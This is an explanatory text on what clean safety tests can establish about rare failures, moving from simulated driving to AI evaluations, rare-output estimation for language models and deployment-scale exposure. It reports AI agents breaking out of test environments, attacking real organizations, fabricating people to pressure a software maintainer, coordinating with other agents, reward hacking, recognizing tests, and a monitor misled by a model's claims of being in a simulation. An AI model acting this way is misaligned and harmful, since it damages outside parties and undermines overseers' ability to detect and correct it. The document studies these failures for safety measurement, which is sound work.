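The example of braking and cut-ins assumed that the two events are independent. On a real highway, drivers often change lanes because someone ahead has braked. If a cut-in follows hard braking 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the true crash rate is ten in a million. The tester's 4,000 runs would still give an estimate of one in a million, with a sampling error of 10%. Running 400,000 would reduce the sampling error to 1%, but the estimate would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

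The simulator's model of the car can be wrong in the same way. If the real car fails on 1 in 5 of the dangerous trips, perhaps because its brakes respond more slowly on a wet road, the true rate is twice the estimate. Under Butler and Finelli's exception for slow systems, a tester who runs the real program avoids this error, but the inputs still have to arrive in realistic proportions.

A situation missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate, however often it happens on the road. If a simulator has no stopped school buses, neither training its traffic nor weighting the results can account for them. The tester has to add the share of real trips that include a stopped school bus to the bound, as with any untested situation.

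Finding faults in simulation depends much less on accurate frequencies than estimating a failure rate does. If a simulated crash also happens when engineers stage the same situation on a test track, the fault is real, even if the simulator was wrong by a factor of 100 about how often the situation arises.

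## What clean AI safety evaluations establish

Many safety evaluations of AI models are simulations too. A tester writes a scenario, runs the model through it repeatedly, and counts the runs in which the model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its user or sabotaging the work. Developers publish these counts in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and many are zero. If a model behaves well in all 100 runs, the bound on its failure rate is about 3%. Even if real use closely resembled the test, that bound would allow up to about 30,000 failures in a million uses.

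### Published zeros

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later built a simplified simulation of the attack and tested eight of its own models in it. None attacked the simulated site. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack, or cheat to earn its training reward, attacked it in 38% of runs.

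The error bar on the 38% extends from about 26% to 52%, the width that 50 runs would produce. If each of the other models also had about 50 runs, the upper bound for each is 5.8%. The altered model makes the eight zeros more informative because it shows that the scenario can provoke the attack. Without it, the zeros could have come from a broken simulation.

The number of scenarios matters as well as the number of runs. Another Anthropic test, of whether models twist evidence to justify what they are doing, runs each of 12 scenarios five times. For a model that behaved well in all 60 runs, the bound would be 4.9% if the runs were independent and 22% if every repeat of a scenario ended the same way. The true figure lies between these, depending on the design effect.

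A test that finds no failures can bound the failure rate only if the number of runs is known. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The testers found no sabotage, but their summary does not give the number of runs, so a reader cannot calculate an upper bound on the sabotage rate from it. Two of the models also often refused to do the research. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so those runs don't count toward the bound. If half of 100 clean runs were refusals, the bound would be about 6% instead of 3%.

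### Ten runs out of 122

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been testing seven models' hacking on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

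The overall rate is 8.2%, but the models differed a great deal. AISI's totals imply these counts:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 15% |

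(The zero-failure bound for 44 runs is 6.6%. The interval in the table is slightly wider because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the top instead of 5%.)

If Mythos 5 and the five other models had been equally prone to such behavior, the chance that all nine bad runs came from Mythos 5 would be about 1 in 900. But each of the other five had only about nine runs, if AISI divided them evenly, and nine clean runs give an upper bound of 28% on a model's rate of such behavior. A model as prone as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of nine clean runs.

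The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One bad run could therefore make the next more likely. Counting the 19 actions instead of the 10 runs would make the dependence worse, since most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

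AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

### Why the rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound

Testers choose hard scenarios because a few hundred ordinary requests would rarely reveal a failure. Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. Among Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester steered each run toward bad behavior, so Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would produce lower rates. Anthropic does not know how often such impossible tasks arise in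 real use. If one real use in 100,000 resembled the exercise, a model that failed 31% of the time would cause about three such failures in a million uses.

A model can also behave worse in real use than in testing, because real use includes situations that no tester thought of. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its audits before release did not show how Mythos 5 would behave in one. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

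### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Souly and colleagues measure this recognition in two ways. For the unprompted measure, another model searches the transcripts for any mention of being tested, and people check what it finds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5's rate was zero, but the testers could not see its reasoning.

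For the prompted measure, testers show the model two transcripts, one from real use and one from a test, and ask which is the test. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated environment itself contained few clues that it was a test. The models were much better at identifying the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were more sensitive than anything in the real transcripts.

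Souly and colleagues think the second kind of clue may weaken the evidence less, because a model given the same sensitive task at a real AI company would be just as suspicious. Its behavior in the test would then still be a fair guide to its behavior in real use. This works only if the sensitive tasks in real use resemble the ones in the test.

Clean runs can count for less if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 100 runs but mentions in 36 of them that it might be in a test. Counting only the other 64 raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 3% to 4.6%, and that may still be too low, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Recognition can also increase during training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI found that mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run.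 OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of evaluations like these.

An evaluation with obvious signs of simulation could make a model look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of such runs with Mythos 5, the model thought the whole environment was fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people it met for bots or actors.

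### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

One way to address both unrealistic scenarios and evaluation awareness is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader measures the real rate.

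The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, they got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. The new model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as rarely as in real use. OpenAI notes that simulating more conversations improves coverage without anyone having to write new tests.

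The method makes it possible to test for much lower rates. Before looking at the real data, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 clean replies. Collecting that many from handwritten scenarios would be very slow.

For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast error was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. The forecasts were also no better on average than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed.

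The conversations in the main study came from ChatGPT and excluded business accounts and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Each test covered a single reply, whereas the agents that attacked real systems in 2026 worked for hours. Such long runs are harder to recreate because the results of an agent's actions depend on the outside world. Outside researchers also lack access to the private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using public chat collections instead, and Williams and colleagues found that one such collection gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

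### When a model does the grading

Nobody can read 100,000 transcripts, so another model usually grades them. The grader can raise false alarms or miss real failures. In AISI's sabotage tests, the grader flagged a small share of runs. People read a sample of these and found that all were false alarms, mostly because the tested model had a reasonable justification for doing the task less well than it could. Checking flagged runs removes false alarms but cannot find failures that the grader missed, so a reported count of zero could still be wrong. Souly and colleagues also found it hard to tune the grader because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on.

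Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts helps estimate how many failures the grader missed. If people read 300 and find no failure, at most about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain one. Reading 300 random transcripts without a grader would give the same bound, which is too weak to support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

Testers can instead plant failures. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and asked a person working with an automated auditor to pick them out. The audit caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. With three catches out of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The three models had also not learned to hide what they were doing, so the test gives little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that conceals its intentions.

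A model's own explanation can mislead a grader into missing a failure. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of a real attack by Mythos 5, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. If the monitor flagged none of 1,000 independent actions of this kind, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions would be 0.6% at a detection rate of 50%, and 30% at a detection rate of 1%.

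### Breaches that nobody had looked for

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but some of the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises. Mythos 5 was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find secret information on another computer. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security company's stolen credentials to get into that company's systems.

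The earliest of these breaches happened in April 2026, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found all three cases the next day, contacted the organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the breaches. For more than three months, the record of these evaluations had looked clean because nobody was checking for this kind of failure.

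The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access, and it found six bad ones, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how the models behave, because only runs with an open connection and a reason to use it tested the behavior, and the number of such runs is unclear.

The review also missed a set of runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass. The search found the four known breaches again and no others as serious. Finding all four known breaches is reassuring, but by itself it still allows a miss rate of up to 53%.

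Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with stronger clues that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that a second independent testing firm, besides AISI, had found more cases from July.

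### Unable or unwilling

Some evaluations measure capability, or what a model can do if someone wants it to, and others measure propensity, or what it tends to do. Anthropic kept the break-ins in its Hugging Face simulation easy so that a count of zero would reflect low propensity rather than low capability. AISI's hacking exercise measured capability, so the institute removed the filters and allowed internet access.

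A clean capability result can support a broader claim, because a model that cannot write working malware will not do so in any situation, including untested ones. But the testers may have failed to bring out the ability, for example by giving the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. An attacker can also keep trying. If a model fails at a dangerous task in 100 attempts, its success rate could still be 3%, and at that rate an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

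A model with a clean propensity result may well be able to do the harmful thing. The result covers only situations like those in the test. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or when some other trigger appears, and their runs would not have shown such sabotage.

### Hours of red-teaming

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave or get around its safeguards. Developers often report how many hours red-teamers spent without success. Suppose a red team spends 3,000 hours trying to make a model give instructions for a weapon and fails. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that people of the same skill, working in the same way, would succeed less than once per 1,000 hours on average. If a million users each spent an hour trying, that limit would still allow up to about 1,000 successes.

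The hours are not independent, however, because a tester who uses up their best ideas early learns less from later hours. If 100 people each supplied 30 of the 3,000 hours, a cautious assessor could treat each person as one trial. This gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of similar people who would succeed in 30 hours. Future attackers may also know tricks that nobody on the team knew.

Once someone finds a way around a safeguard and publishes it, anyone can use it on every copy of the model, as with any design fault. Red-team hours are therefore evidence of how much effort the first successful attack takes, but not of the failure rate after it.

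### What evaluations do well

Even short evaluations are good at finding common failures. A failure that happens in 10% of runs has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 independent runs, and developers can then fix it before release. Refuting a claim of safety also takes far less evidence than supporting one. In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. That would rule out a claim that they do so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, even allowing for considerable dependence between the runs.

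Evaluations can also compare models under the same conditions, even if the rates do not carry over to real use. The gap between Mythos 5's 82% and Opus 5's 31% is far larger than chance would produce in 150 runs. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

Small differences between models take many more runs to detect than large ones. If one version fails in 5% of runs and another in 10%, a test needs about 430 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on Anthropic's evaluations, but the gap was within the variation the company had seen before. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the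 exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behavior.

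## Estimating rare failures of language models from small samples

The evaluations described so far mark each run as good or bad, so a model that nearly complied with a dangerous request gets the same mark as one that never came close. With a language model, a tester can measure more finely by calculating the probability of a particular reply, even one the model never writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. If a harmful reply has four tokens with probabilities of 1%, 50%, 90% and 80%, the model will give it 0.36% of the time. A tester who sampled 100 replies would have a 70% chance of never seeing it.

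### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this measurement to predict failures among far more queries than they had tested. They call the chance that a query produces a particular behavior the query's elicitation probability. For most of their tests, they chose one harmful sentence for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and calculated the probability that Claude models would answer with it. Another model wrote 100,000 differently worded queries for each question.

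The forecast starts with the elicitation probability p of each query in a small evaluation set. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the share of queries scoring higher:

ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

In n queries, the worst one should be at about the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

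score of the worst query = −(ln n + b) / a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory and corresponds to a shape ξ of zero in the formula for near-crashes. Jones and colleagues assumed this shape partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with training. They tested the assumption but did not prove it.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the worst has 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). If the scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the worst query's exponent by the same proportion. Here it shrinks by a third, from 6 for 100 queries to 4 for 1,000, so the predicted values are 2.67 for 10,000 queries, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for 1 million.

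| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The same line gives an average elicitation probability of about 1.3 in a million, so a million queries with one reply each would have a 73% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. About half of that risk comes from queries rarer than 1 in 20,000, which the tester has probably never seen. An ordinary test with one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing, and its zero-failure bound would be 1 in 330. The forecast is over 2,000 times lower than that bound, but it holds only if the line continues beyond the sampled queries.

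### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with the results for much larger sets of the same queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Queries measured | Queries forecast | Error of the fitted line | Error of the bell curve |
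|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query for a harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | up to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 100 to 1,000 | about 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1,000 | up to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst instructions for a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | up to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Of the forecasts for the worst query, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

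The last row of the table covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of instructions from imaginary developers. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice on such a question may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

The probability of one sentence also understates the danger, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. When no query in the evaluation set had more than a 50% chance of getting such a reply, but the worst query in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

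### Searching for inputs or modeling activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied a simpler version of the problem. Their models always wrote the most probable next token, so the only randomness was in the input. They estimated how often a random input would make a model write a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

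Two of their methods searched for inputs that made the token likely and applied importance sampling to them. Two others modeled the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The better of these split the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,000 real runs into about 4 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of synthetic runs that lead to the token.

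Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but it requires finding an input that triggers the output, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Treating the output as random would still give the right probability for each possible output.

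Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because its search finds no inputs that produce them. Wu and Hilton's activation method tends to overestimate because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent, which they may not be. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the activations, which was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when they penalized errors in both directions about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

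### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

When a language model chooses its words partly at random, the same query can get a harmless reply many times before it gets a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random, it gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For Phi-4, the corresponding shares were 1% and 27%.

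These figures depend on another model that judged whether each reply was harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

Researchers avoided sampling 10,000 replies by making an unsafe version of each model. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added it to the activations while the model was writing. The altered model gives harmful replies much more often, and importance sampling corrects for this when estimating the original model's rate. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

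The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues could also check it against only 10,000 samples per query, far too few to test some of its estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion. Testing a method where failures are frequent enough to count cannot show that it works where they are far rarer, a problem similar to the one Butler and Finelli raised about experiments on independence. Wu and Hilton could check estimates near one in a billion only because their models were so small.

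Other recent methods focus on the choice of inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a program that learns which test questions a model tends to get wrong, asks more of those, and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. It estimates error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 to within about 1% of their value. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, plain sampling would need 100 million questions to reach the same precision. Models that all scored above 99.9% had error rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

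Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting on commercial models, where they could see only the replies. They measured how often a random prompt made a model write or reason for far too long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went past 20,000 tokens on about 1 prompt in 3,000, an estimate that took 3,700 queries. GPT-5.4 did so on about 1 in 76. These rates apply only to the artificial prompts, which the researchers built from the vocabulary of a separate small model. When they used a different small model's vocabulary, the rate for one NVIDIA model fell from 55% to 0.9%. They do not present these rates as estimates for real use.

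### Why forecasts can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes why the straight-line forecast goes wrong. Part of the error is random and, with ten fitted scores, tends to make the forecast too high. The rest depends on the model. The line may bend beyond the measured queries, or the evaluation set may lack a rare kind of query, which makes the forecast too low.

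As with near-crashes, a bend can be too slight to notice in the data. Suppose the shape ξ in the worked example is not exactly zero, while the 1-in-100 query and the scale σ stay the same.

| Shape ξ | Worst of 1,000 queries | Worst of 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 15 |
| +0.1 | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 2.6 |

The tester can measure only the middle column, where the three cases are within a factor of 2.4 of one another, but the forecasts for a million queries differ by a factor of 46. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. They think the method could extend to billions of queries because that takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This is much riskier than it looks, because a small bend in the curve can greatly change the forecast.

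Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. These prompts are a harder test than queries that a single model wrote from the same instructions.

In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one. A forecast from the 44 prompts could not account for attacks missing from that set. When the researchers drew the evaluation set only from the mildest kind of attack, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled.

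Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and also made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But without a safeguard to prevent it from doing so, the training improved the forecast by making the model worse. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

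Rewording a request can also greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking variations of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst variation. They then successfully forecast the risk of unseen queries, but they had split the variations at random between the set used to make the forecast and the set used to test it, so nearly every request in the second set also appeared in the first with different wording. The second set was also only 2.3 times as large as the first.

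Drawing an evaluation from real conversations reduces the mismatch between testing and use. Forecasts that Williams and colleagues made this way had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. But Eshra and colleagues point out that counting failures in replayed conversations still cannot measure how often the rarest ones occur. Attackers also change their methods in response to the model, so their past queries are a poor sample of their future ones.

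### Hidden triggers and long tasks

A model might behave well on almost every query but misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears. Its elicitation probabilities on ordinary queries could all be tiny and lie exactly on a straight line, while the probability on a query containing the phrase is close to 100%. If the evaluation set lacks the phrase, measuring probabilities instead of counting failures won't reveal the problem, so the tester has to allow for untested queries separately, as with a pass-or-fail test.

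Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for models that behave badly only outside testing. Testers would define a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive in use, even if most of those inputs are very unlikely, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over that range. If the trigger is as hard to find as the input that produced a given cryptographic hash, searching for it will fail, and only methods that model the activations could work. So far researchers have tested these methods only on single-token outputs of very small models.

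With one calculation, a tester can find the probability that a model will write a particular harmful sentence. On a long task, though, an agent can break into a computer through a huge number of command sequences, so the tester has to run the whole task repeatedly, and a single run may last hours.

Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from each turn. As in simulated traffic with many drivers, the product becomes unstable as the number of decisions grows. If the natural logarithm of each turn's weight typically varies by 0.5, independently of the other turns, then after 100 turns the product would commonly differ from its typical value by a factor of about 150. They have not tested this extension, and their experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

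## Billions of uses as evidence and as a multiplier of rare failures

A chatbot in public use handles far more messages than researchers could ever sample. ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over 100 million paying users by December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

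In July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, OpenAI put its traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 25 a week per user. People have tended to use it more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so 25 is probably a cautious figure for 2026. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send more than 4 billion messages a day, or about 1.5 trillion a year.

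Agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of answering single messages, have much less exposure. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that Codex, its programming agent, had over 2 million weekly users. If each gave it ten tasks a week, Codex would do about a billion tasks a year.

### One formula for both effects

By the rule of three, n clean uses give an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. Over the next N uses, the expected number of failures is therefore at most

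N × 3/n = 3 × N/n

A billion failure-free uses put an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the failure rate, which would be an extraordinary result for a laboratory test. If a trillion uses follow, the same bound allows 3,000 failures.

If a system has had no failures, the average number of future failures the bound allows depends only on the ratio of future use to past use. After one year without failures, the bound allows an average of up to three in the next year, both for a lift that makes 100,000 trips a year and for a chatbot that answers 1.5 trillion messages a year. Heavier use lowers the bound on the failure rate per message but not the bound on failures in the coming year. To show with 95% confidence that the next year has at most a 10% chance of any failure, either system would need about 28 years without failures at the same level of use.

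If a company checks only a sample of its traffic, n is the size of the sample, but N still covers every use.

| Uses checked, with no failure found | Bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in the next trillion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3,000 |
| 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion | 3 |

The first row is close to the limit of what OpenAI can show before a release by replaying conversations, which Williams and colleagues put at about 0.003% of replies. A model that misbehaves slightly less often than that could still do so about 120,000 times a day if it handles 4 billion messages.

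### Rates measured in real use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the few published rates for rare and serious situations in a deployed model. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each kind of distress and good and bad replies. Clinicians reviewed its definitions, and the company then estimated how common the signs were in real traffic. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users that month. The Australian Psychological Society used that figure in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* to convert the percentages for psychosis and suicide into numbers of people.

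| Signs of | Share of users in a week | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages | Estimated fall in inadequate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | about 80% |

The categories overlap, and the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The last column compares an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version.

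These figures describe a single week. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for the year would be between 560,000, if they were always the same people, and 29 million, if they were different people each week. At 1.2 billion users, the same percentages would give 840,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, and that later figures might not be comparable.

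OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms can outnumber real cases here, as in the newborn screening program. Suppose its system catches 80% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the rest. If only 0.025% of users, or 200,000 people, showed such signs, the system would flag 0.07% of users. With no false alarms, the same 0.07% would imply that 700,000 people showed them. To rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000, reviewers would have to check about 6,000 users without such signs and find that the system had flagged none of them.

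These are all rates of difficult situations, so to get a failure rate an assessor also needs to know how often ChatGPT replied badly in them. At 25 messages per user, 800 million users send about 20 billion messages a week, of which about 10 million would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If ChatGPT replied badly to 1% of those, there would be 100,000 bad replies a week.

For real traffic, OpenAI reports only the relative improvement, not the failure rates. A 65% fall could be from 3% to about 1%, or from 0.03% to about 0.01%, and the first would leave 100 times as many bad replies. OpenAI does give rates for a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, where the updated model met its standard in 91% of cases, up from 77%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The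 standard also leaves room for judgment, as clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Even with an exact count of a chatbot's bad replies, there would be no benchmark rate to judge it against. Waymo's crashes can be compared with those of human drivers on the same streets, but nobody knows how distressed people who used a chatbot would have fared with a search engine, a friend or no one to talk to. The Australian Psychological Society notes one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. Determining whether a chatbot's replies changed the outcome in such a case requires investigating that case.

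### What heavy use measures well

A large volume of use gives excellent evidence about failures that are frequent, easy to detect and independent of one another. If ChatGPT garbled one reply in a million, it would do so about 4,000 times a day. A company that could detect every garbled reply would know the rate to within about 3% after one day.

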